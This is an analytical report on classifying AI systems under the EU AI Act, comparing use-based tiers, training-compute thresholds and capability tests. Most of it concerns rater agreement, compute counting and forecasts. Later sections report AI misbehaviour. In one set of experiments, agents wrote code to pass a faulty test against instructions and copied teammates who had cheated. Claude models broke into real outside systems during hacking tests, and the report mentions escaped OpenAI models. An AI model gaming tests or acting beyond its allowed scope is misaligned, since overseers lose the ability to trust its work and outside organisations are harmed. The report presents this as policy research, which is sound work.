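Every value is below the convention's minimum, even for lawyers and obvious cases. The tree seems to have helped people without legal training on the obvious systems, but agreement on the difficult ones fell almost to chance. Accuracy on the obvious systems rose from 65.6% to 71.9%, or from 21 to 23 correct answers out of 32, a difference that could easily be luck.

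The tree may have helped so little with the difficult systems because its first question was whether the system might significantly harm fundamental rights and EU values. Participants who answered this differently took different branches at the start, and the later questions couldn't lead them to the same class. One of the difficult systems measured a lorry driver's tiredness and played a sound to keep the driver going for longer. Some participants considered this an unacceptable manipulation of behaviour, while others saw a workplace tool that benefited drivers and put it in the high-risk class. Several participants with a background in ethics tended to call everything prohibited.

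People disagreed even about an "obvious" system. The researchers classed software that recognises patients' emotions as high-risk, but nearly half of the participants who used the tree judged it limited-risk because it was meant to help patients.

These results probably understate how well people would agree today. The final Act describes many of its high-risk uses in more detail than the draft did. The participants also worked from descriptions about a sentence long and spent an average of less than two minutes on each system. Several asked for more information about the system's purpose, data and output, which a real provider would have.

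### Five experts and two systems

Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) report a small test under the current law in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*. They built a program that reads a system's documentation, classifies the system and lists requirements for it. To check it, they asked five AI ethics experts to assess two open-source systems themselves.

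One system ranks job applicants' CVs, and all five experts called it high-risk. The other outlines organs in medical scans and predicts facts about the patient's body. Three experts called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one could not tell, so only three of the ten possible pairs of experts agreed. The researchers had chosen this system because its classification was open to dispute. The program had put it under biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by traits read from their bodies.

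The hiring tool was easier to classify because ranking applicants is on the Act's list almost word for word. Missing information doesn't fully explain the difference between the two results, since the program looked for 44 facts that could affect the class and failed to find 38 of them for the hiring tool and 39 for the medical one.

The experts' judgments may also have been less independent than they seem, because the same workbook asked them to rate 37 requirements that apply only to high-risk systems, which could have hinted at the expected answer. Two systems are far too few to give a general rate of agreement. Together with the Delft results, though, they suggest that people agree on the central examples of a class but soon disagree about less central ones.

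The European Commission could test fairly cheaply whether its final guidelines help officials classify systems consistently. It could give officials from several countries the same fifty product files, ask half of the officials to use the guidelines, and compare the two groups. This would be worth doing before December 2027, when the duties for listed high-risk uses begin. The appliedAI Institute for Europe warns that without clear guidance, authorities in different places may reach conflicting conclusions about the same system.

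### Where people get stuck

Schnitzer and colleagues, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, watched 11 employees classify their own systems with a web-based questionnaire, then gave an improved version to 67 others, who worked without an observer. The answers show which parts of the rules cause trouble, and 21 of the 67 reported difficulty with particular questions. Because the employees classified their own systems, the study can't show whether two people would put the same system in the same class.

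Nine people named the question about EU product law as the problem. To answer it, they had to know whether one of about twenty other laws covered their product and whether that law required an outside check. Few engineers know both. The term "safety component" also caused confusion, because the AI Act and the EU's older machinery law define it differently. Someone who knows the machinery law's definition may apply it confidently and put the system in the wrong class.

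In the observed sessions, several people misread the questions about banned practices as being about how someone might misuse their system, rather than about its intended use. Others were unsure of an answer but carried on. More people may therefore have had difficulty than the 21 who reported it.

The participants looked up definitions and worked examples more than any other kind of help. The Commission's draft guidelines contain many examples, which may reduce disagreement about the kinds of product they cover. A provider with an unusual product would still have to decide which example the product most resembles.

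Training could help too. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), four raters from the same institution reached a kappa of 0.69 after practising with a shared codebook. However, they were sorting 87 legal requirements by type, such as rules about documentation, rather than classifying AI systems. They practised on 21 of those requirements until their agreement was high enough, then included those 21 in the final count. The result is a reason to train officials together, but it is only weak evidence of how consistently they would classify products.

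Software could also do the classifying, since it can apply one reading of the law to every case. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) tested such a program on 339 invented systems. The program's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was 0.87 for prohibited systems and 0.85 for high-risk ones. But a language model had written each description to fit a chosen class, so the test probably contained few of the borderline products that people disagree about. The researchers also note that the Act doesn't explicitly define the boundary between limited and minimal risk.

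### What to count as training compute

A compute threshold avoids arguments about purpose, but two people will get the same total only if they count the same operations. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission's 2025 rules require developers to count pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model.

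A model's class can depend on whether people count the compute used to generate synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, 1 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and another 1 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Without the synthetic data, it would be 9.5 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, proposes that the rule no longer count compute spent on generating synthetic data. It argues that developers rarely use everything they generate, so this compute has no direct connection to the data in the final training run. The objection is partly convincing, because if a developer generates ten million pages and keeps one million, it is unclear why the other nine million should make the model more capable. But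 the data may be valuable because the developer kept only the best tenth. Excluding this compute would also let developers stay below the threshold by moving compute from training into data generation.

California's law also counts training after the original run, but it doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer could therefore correctly report a smaller total to California than to the EU for the same model.

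Copies and modifications need their own rules. According to Technology's Legal Edge, if a developer makes a smaller version of a model by distillation, or by quantization (storing its parameters less precisely), the compute for the original model also counts. If the original took 10^24 FLOP and the distillation took 10^22, someone who counted only the distillation would put the smaller model well below the 10^23 FLOP guide for general-purpose models, while someone who followed the guidelines would put it above.

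According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the limit would be 10^25 FLOP. Most companies that adapt a model will use far less. A company close to the limit would need to know the original total, which the first developer may not have published.

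### Some models need a judgement as well as a count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow exceptions to the 10^23 FLOP rule of thumb in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech, sharpen images, play chess or forecast the weather is not general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train. A model below the figure can still be general-purpose if it handles an unusually wide range of tasks.

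Classifying a model partly by its range of tasks is sensible, because a chess program shouldn't have a chatbot's duties. But someone has to decide how many tasks make a wide range. A model that transcribes speech has one task. If it also translates, summarises and answers questions about the speech, two officials with the same compute figure could disagree about its class.

The Commission considered listing the tasks a general-purpose model must be able to do, but decided this was not feasible. It may use benchmarks for this purpose in the future.

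### Estimates from outside

A developer with full records can calculate a system's training compute fairly precisely, since the two standard methods differ by a factor of only about 1.4 on average. Outsiders often have to guess the inputs, and the errors in their guesses multiply together.

If a developer has published nothing about a model, an outsider might guess that it uses 200 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true total could be anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the EU threshold.

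Real lists contain many such cases. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* reports that by July 2025 Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the 10^23 FLOP level and another 126 that might have passed it. Outsiders were therefore unsure about nearly two-fifths of the 327 candidates, even though the question was a simple yes or no.

Even a published estimate can leave a model's class in doubt. If Epoch AI's figure for Metabrain were 10% too high, the model would fall below the EU threshold. Estimates can also be wrong for a whole company at once, as they were for Anthropic before its disclosure in December 2026.

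The EU's AI Office doesn't have to rely on such estimates, because it can now demand documents from developers. Journalists, researchers and rival companies can't, so they may be unable to tell whether a developer has wrongly left its model out of the class.

### One model, two test scores

Two people can run the same capability test correctly and get different results. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model reasons in unfamiliar interactive environments. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports both figures, which come from ARC Prize, the test's operator.

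If a law put every model that scored 75% or more in a stricter class, Astra would be in that class with one set-up and outside it with the other. The set-up could also change the order of the leading models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up, so it would be in the stricter class and Astra would not, even though Astra scored 100% with the other set-up.

Lawmakers could prevent this disagreement by specifying the set-up, but each choice has a drawback. A standard set-up treats all developers alike and lets outsiders repeat the test, but it may underestimate what a determined user could get from the model. A set-up adapted to each model comes closer to showing its full ability, but two teams of testers may not adapt it equally well, and a developer that wants a low score has little reason to try. A regulator testing for dangerous abilities should probably care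 more about the highest score anyone can get. The configuration employers will use matters more when comparing hiring tools.

Some tests also need people to judge the results. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of cyber risks in language models, had three annotators score the same items on a scale divided into bands. Pairs of annotators chose the same band in 52.5% of comparisons and were within one band of each other in 86.8%, so they differed by exactly one band in about a third. A difference of one band changes a system's class only when the system is near the border between two classes.

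The annotators' weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.65 with one common way of weighting and 0.52 with another, even though their answers were the same. This is a good reason not to rank criteria by comparing kappas from different studies.

### Comparing the three kinds of criterion

No study has asked the same people to classify the same systems by purpose, compute and capability, and measured how much they agree on each. But the evidence shows where disagreements arise and what could reduce them.

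| Criterion | What people disagree about | Size of the disagreement | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The system's purpose and the meaning of legal terms | Alpha of 0.23 to 0.32 with the draft text; five out of five experts agreed on a hiring tool | Examples, training and court rulings |
| Production (training compute) | What to count; for outsiders, the inputs too | A factor of about 1.4 between methods; 126 of 327 models uncertain from outside | A fixed counting rule and access to records |
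| Capability | The set-up and, in some tests, the scoring | 100% or 70.3% for the same model; the same band in 52.5% of comparisons | A fixed test procedure and automatic scoring |

Training compute gives the most consistent classifications among people who can see the records. An error of a factor of 1.4 can change the class only of models close to a threshold, which for the EU's threshold means roughly 7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Everyone with the records should agree that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is above it. For outsiders, this advantage largely disappears unless the developer publishes the figures.

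Automatically scored capability tests could come close to that level of agreement if the law specified the test's version, set-up and number of attempts. Tests that rely on human judgement would need trained scorers, and probably several for each borderline item.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle for use criteria than for compute, because outsiders can often read a product's advertised purpose on its website. But more information doesn't always settle the matter. Two people can know exactly what the lorry driver's alarm does and still disagree about whether it manipulates the driver. Nobody can say in advance how close such a system is to the border, whereas they can with a numerical threshold. The AI Act reduces the problem by naming particular uses, which works for the hiring tool. People will probably agree least where the Act relies on broad terms, such as "significant risk" in the exemption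 and "safety component" in the product route.

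## Does the class predict capability or harm?

Everyone with access to a developer's records can agree that a model took 10^26 FLOP to train, but this helps a regulator only if compute is related to danger. For a compute threshold to work, models trained with more compute must be more capable, and more capable models must be able to do more harm. The AI Act's high-risk list doesn't use compute or capability, so it depends only on a link between a system's legal tier and the harm the system causes. The evidence is best for the link between compute and capability, although that link has been weakening.

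### Less compute for the same ability

When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI, and more pretraining reliably produced a stronger model. Developers have since learned to get far more capability from the same amount of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, with GPT-3, from 2020. Both took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

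Anson Ho, who wrote that article, guesses that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table uses those rates to show how much compute it would later take to match the capability of a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today.

| | Twofold a year | Tenfold a year | Fiftyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
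| **After one year** | 5 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 2 × 10^23 |
| **After two years** | 2.5 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 4 × 10^21 |

At the middle rate, the later model would need only 10^23 FLOP after two years, which is the European Commission's rule-of-thumb minimum for calling a model general-purpose.

Ho describes the evidence for these rates as "pretty shoddy". Developers often keep their training compute secret, benchmarks become too easy before researchers can follow a long trend, and some trend lines are based on only a handful of models. The error bars on published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its high figure by combining the results for different capability levels with subjective weights. But even at the slowest rate in Ho's range, a model trained two years from now could match today's threshold models with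 a quarter of the compute.

Some better methods may save more compute for developers who already use the most. Ho cites experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern continued up to the frontier, better methods would help the largest developers most, and compute would still separate them from other developers. But the largest of these experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the EU threshold.

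### Reasoning training and repeated attempts

A training compute total counts every operation equally, though some kinds of training improve a model much more per operation than others. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI made o1 by adding reasoning training to GPT-4o, using less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. Epoch AI estimates that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. Part of o1's gain came from letting it think for longer before answering, which uses compute that a training total doesn't include.

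Models can fall on the wrong side of a compute threshold. Suppose one developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and 8 × 10^23 for reasoning training. The total, 9.8 × 10^24, is just below the EU threshold. A developer who used 1.1 × 10^25 on pretraining alone would be above it, though their model would probably be weaker.

The effect is large enough to change the pace of the whole field. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI started from a smaller model and concentrated on the later stages of training. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse this, so training compute may not keep falling with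 each new flagship model.

Inference compute weakens the link in another way. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, derive mathematically a pattern that others had found in experiments, in which accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of inference compute. Each tenfold increase then adds about the same number of percentage points. The simplest way to spend the extra compute is to try again. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then over n attempts:

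probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If it succeeds 0.01% of the time, that chance is only about 1%. Training still matters because repetition helps most when the model already has some chance of succeeding. Someone also has to recognise the right answer. This is easy for a hacking task, where the attack either works or doesn't, but hard for a judgement about a job applicant.

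Ansari suggests that, with enough inference compute, a model trained with only 10^24 FLOP might have a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once. Only the second model would be above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

### The objections of Hooker and Ball

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers based partly on Sara Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds, argues that compute does not determine capability and capability does not determine risk. It says thresholds work well for measures such as low birth weight, where clear and direct evidence connects the measure to the harm. For AI, it points out that better data, fine-tuning and new designs can all improve a model without more compute, and that a model's risk also depends on its training data, its safety training and where people use it.

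Cohere has a stake in the rules because it develops language models. Some of its evidence is also weaker than it looks. It cites Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, a model with more than twenty times as many parameters. But training compute depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to parameters in such models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, so a small recent model may have had much more compute than its size suggests. Cohere also objected in its primer that existing models were unlikely to reach the thresholds, but Meta released a Llama 3 model above the EU threshold the same month.

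In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), Dean Ball argues that compute thresholds work poorly over time. Banking law can use a bank's size as a threshold because companies generally want to grow. But compute is a cost, so developers try to get the same result with less of it, even without a legal incentive. Ball argues that if regulators keep raising the threshold to follow the frontier, smaller developers will soon reach the same capabilities below it, but if they leave it alone, it will eventually cover much of the industry.

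According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a regulator would have to raise the threshold about fivefold a year to keep covering only the largest models. If Ho's guess is right, covering every model with a particular dangerous ability would instead require cutting the threshold by a factor of about ten each year.

Defenders answer that a threshold only has to pick out models for scrutiny. Epoch AI lists most of the weaknesses above but still expects new capabilities to keep appearing first among the models with the most compute. It has also found that general capability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date, which fits both sides of the argument. Among models released at about the same time, compute is a reasonable guide to which are stronger, but the same amount of compute corresponds to a different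 level of capability two years later.

This answer would justify a threshold that moves with the frontier to give regulators early warning of new abilities. The answer is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP. The warning is also useful only if weaker developers take a while to catch up.

### How far behind are developers with less compute?

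Comparing Chinese and American developers gives a rough test of how much compute matters. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If compute hardly mattered, such companies should be roughly level with the American leaders. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months in Epoch AI's index, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been four months behind closed models since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

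A lag of a few months may sound like evidence against compute, but it is about what a strong link would produce. If training compute grows fivefold a year and each operation becomes ten times as productive, the leaders' position improves as if their compute had grown fiftyfold. A developer with the same methods and a tenth of the compute would reach the leaders' current position after:

log(10) / log(50) ≈ 0.59 years

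That is about seven months, or between five and twelve using the ends of Ho's range instead of the tenfold guess. The close match is partly luck, because the tenfold gap is in total spending on compute rather than in the training of particular models. Still, compute could have a large effect even if the lag is short, because the field moves fast.

A fixed threshold can nevertheless separate models released only months apart. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train R1 and, much more speculatively, that OpenAI used 4 × 10^25 for o1. The EU threshold falls between these estimates, though R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks soon after o1's release.

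Distillation complicates the test, because some of a small developer's progress may depend on another company's compute. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way, and people have distilled R1 using only about 4 billion tokens. The EU's guidelines count the original model's compute when a developer makes a smaller version of it, but a company that trains on a rival's outputs may not know how much compute the rival used.

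The results of distilling R1 into smaller models also show the limits of the method:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's mathematics score but less than half of its science score. Ho concludes that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it, and that the savings can be much larger for narrow skills. Those larger savings are a problem for a compute threshold, because a regulator may worry about one narrow skill, such as hacking.

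For hacking, the warning period is already short. In July 2026 AISI, the British testing body, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), was four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, its American counterpart, described GLM-5.2 as significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Both descriptions can be true, since AI now improves a lot in a few months. By October, Epoch AI put the gap for the next version, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

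### Does capability lead to harm?

A model can't cause harm that is beyond its abilities, so low capability is a good reason to expect little catastrophic harm. METR relied on this reason in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims the developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk had been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

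The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The review's conclusion supports a capability criterion in one direction only. If the next model is much more capable, the main reason for reassurance disappears, but the model won't necessarily cause a catastrophe.

A second METR review, from November, shows how a model can cross a capability threshold while its risk stays low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk from automating AI research, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold should be crossed before the danger arrives, so membership of the stricter class is weak evidence of present danger.

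Whether a capable model does harm also depends on where people run it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. The models needed hacking skill to break in, but they would have harmed nobody if the tests had been properly isolated.

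Harm also depends on how quickly defenders act. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. A model months behind the frontier was good enough because the defence depended on how quickly updates reached people. The same kind of skill can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's escaped models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way criminals can.

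### Agents that copy one another

Capability tests measure what a model can do, but harm also depends on what it tends to do, which can change when it is around other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. It could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code just to pass the test.

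When agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed each member's code and whether it was accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's parameters stayed the same throughout, so any class based on compute or capability would have too.

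Rejecting the cheats only partly solved the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat still cheated. The cheat had shown them a method that worked. In networks of 256 agents, where nobody marked the code as accepted or rejected, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Group effects can also change which model looks safer. With no accepted cheat in the record, gpt-4.1 cheated 9% of the time and gpt-5.6-terra 17%. After one accepted cheat, the figures were 86% and 58%. The first difference is small and could be chance, but a regulator who tested both models only without a cheating teammate would have no reason to expect gpt-4.1 to cheat so much more often after a teammate's cheat was accepted.

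These results don't show that all AI teams turn to cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. All 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Vaid also cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task. Small changes in wording mattered even without teammates. Telling single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat.

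Testing each agent alone isn't enough for a product made of several agents. If a hiring tool used one agent to check qualifications and others to rank applicants, with a log they could all read, testers would need to run all the agents together and see what happened after one took an accepted shortcut.

### Do the legal tiers predict harm?

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but lawmakers set the tiers by assessing kinds of system in the abstract. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* finds no specific method for calculating risk in any of the official documents, from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines.

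Even the word "combination" can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose one system has a 10% chance each year of causing harm that someone rates at 10, and another has a 0.1% chance of causing harm rated at 1,000. Multiplying probability by severity gives both an expected harm of 1. A regulator who considers severity first, as the Act implies according to the paper, would put the second system in a stricter class. There is also no obvious scale for comparing the severity of an unfair rejection with that of an injury.

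The tiers also take account of benefits. The Act generally bans emotion recognition at work, but classes it as high-risk when it is used for medical or safety purposes. The paper argues that the intrusion can be just as serious in those cases, but that the purpose justifies the lighter class. Two systems could therefore do equal harm and rightly belong in different tiers. Because a tier is partly a judgement about which harms are worth accepting, the tiers should not be expected to match recorded harm perfectly.

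Researchers should still be able to check whether high-risk systems cause more harm than the rest. They could assign each recorded incident to a tier, then divide each tier's incident count by its number of systems. This comparison is difficult because the law affects both the incidents and the records.

Suppose there are 100 high-risk systems and 300 others. In a year without any high-risk duties, 20 of the high-risk systems and 30 of the others cause a serious incident, so the true rates are 20% and 10%. If 80% of incidents in the high-risk class are reported but only 20% of the others, the records contain 16 incidents for the high-risk class and 6 for the rest, or rates of 16% and 2%. The high-risk systems then appear to be eight times as dangerous as the others, although they are only twice as dangerous.

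Now suppose the duties work and halve the number of incidents in the high-risk class, so that the true rate is 10% in both classes. A researcher with complete records might conclude that the class had never predicted harm, even though the high-risk rate would have been 20% without the law.

Incident counts also depend on how thoroughly someone searches. Anthropic found three of its four hacking incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth incident was discovered only when staff gathered material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The four incidents also don't fit neatly into tiers based on intended use, because they happened during testing and the models' targets were supposed to be simulated.

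Because the Act treats older systems leniently, researchers might be able to make a better comparison, between hiring tools launched shortly before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027 and similar tools launched shortly afterwards. They could test both groups for unfair treatment themselves instead of relying on reports. If the later tools did better, that would suggest the duties reduce harm. However, providers with the weakest products might hurry to launch before the deadline, which would skew the comparison.

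### Does compute add anything once capability is known?

Critics of NOVA ask whether processing predicts illness once researchers have accounted for nutrients. For AI, the equivalent question is whether a regulator learns anything from training compute after testing what a model can do.

If a test for a dangerous ability were perfect, knowing a model's class would add nothing to the result. When a test misses some cases, the class still helps predict which of the models that pass have the ability. Suppose a test detects the ability in 80% of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. Suppose also that half of large models, those trained with the most compute, have the ability, compared with 2% of small models. Of 100 large models, 50 have the ability and the test misses 10 of them, so 60 models pass and about 17% of those have the ability. Of 1,000 small models, 20 have the ability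 and the test misses 4, so 984 pass and about 0.4% of those have the ability.

Real tests can leave similar uncertainty about what a model can do. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from those tests. After also considering the trend from earlier models and some information from Anthropic, it judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. Training compute could be useful as similar background evidence.

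Public test scores may also overstate the capability of models from developers with less compute. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Ho's possible explanation is that distilled models may do better on familiar benchmarks than on others. But openness isn't the same as low compute, and open models may have done worse on some private benchmarks because outside companies hosted them poorly.

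Compute is less likely to help predict a specific skill that a general score misses. The median correlation between Epoch AI's index and the benchmarks that go into it is 0.90, but the lowest is 0.46, so the index is a poor guide to some abilities. Compute mostly tracks the same general ability as the index, so it probably misses those abilities too. For example, the two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro differed in hacking skill because of their training material. A regulator interested in that skill would learn more from a second hacking test than from the compute figure.

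## How can the criteria be combined, and how would developers adapt?

Regulators can use a criterion that is easy to apply to choose which models to examine, and a more accurate one to decide what their developers must do. They can also raise a threshold as the field grows, regulate companies instead of models, or add rules for models already in use. Developers would respond differently to each design.

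### A filter followed by a test

Suppose developers release 200 models in a year and 20 of them are dangerous. A compute threshold flags 60 models, including 18 of the dangerous ones. The regulator then gives those 60 a test that detects 90% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of harmless ones (its specificity). The test detects about 16 of the 18 dangerous models (18 × 0.90) and wrongly flags about 2 of the 42 harmless ones (42 × 0.05).

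| | Models tested | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Share of flagged models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold alone** | 0 | 18 | 42 | 30% |
| **Test for every model** | 200 | 18 | 9 | 67% |
| **Threshold, then test** | 60 | 16 | 2 | 89% |

Adding the test to the threshold spares about 40 harmless models the heavier duties but wrongly clears about 2 dangerous ones. Compared with testing every model, the combination requires 140 fewer tests and produces about 7 fewer false alarms, but it misses about 2 more dangerous models.

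The combination misses about four dangerous models. Two were trained with too little compute to reach the threshold for testing. They might be distilled models, specialised ones such as a protein designer, or models that become dangerous only when a user pays for many attempts. The other two were tested and passed, perhaps because the testers chose a poor set-up. A better test could catch those two, but not the two below the threshold.

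Lowering the threshold would help a little. If the lower threshold flagged 100 models, including 19 of the dangerous ones, the regulator would run 40 more tests to find about one more dangerous model. Testing a random tenth of the 140 unflagged models would be even less efficient, with less than a one-in-five chance of finding at least one of the two dangerous models among them.

Pistillo and colleagues discuss a "safety buffer", a threshold set below the level at which lawmakers expect danger. They note that improvements made after the main training run can be equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. If lawmakers thought that models became dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, a buffer of that size would put the threshold between about 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is within that range.

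### A threshold that follows the largest model

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models it will cover by estimating the total compute available for AI, the share that developers would spend on training, and how they would divide that share among large and small models. They also forecast the effect of a relative threshold. In one version, a regulator would identify the largest training run so far and, for the next three months, cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute.

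The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2025** | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| **2026** | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| **2027** | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| **2028** | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

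The table makes the extra workload from fixed thresholds look larger than it is, because the last column counts only one year's new models. The medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028, roughly three times as many as the relative threshold would cover that year.

Epoch AI's latest available count, from about the middle of 2025, lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be above it. The total was already within the forecast range for the end of that year, but it is too old to test the forecast for 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the following months.

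Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, but they had also used data from those years to build the forecast. Every actual count fell within their 90% ranges, though the overlap makes this weaker support. Their data also leave out less prominent models, which would make the totals too low. The figures for 10^26 FLOP could be too high, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute than that. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 in its more extreme scenarios. Both forecasts use the same database, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

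A problem with a relative threshold is that a developer's duties depend on what its rivals do. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would have risen about ninefold at the next update. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would have been covered if Anthropic had released it before the update, but not after.

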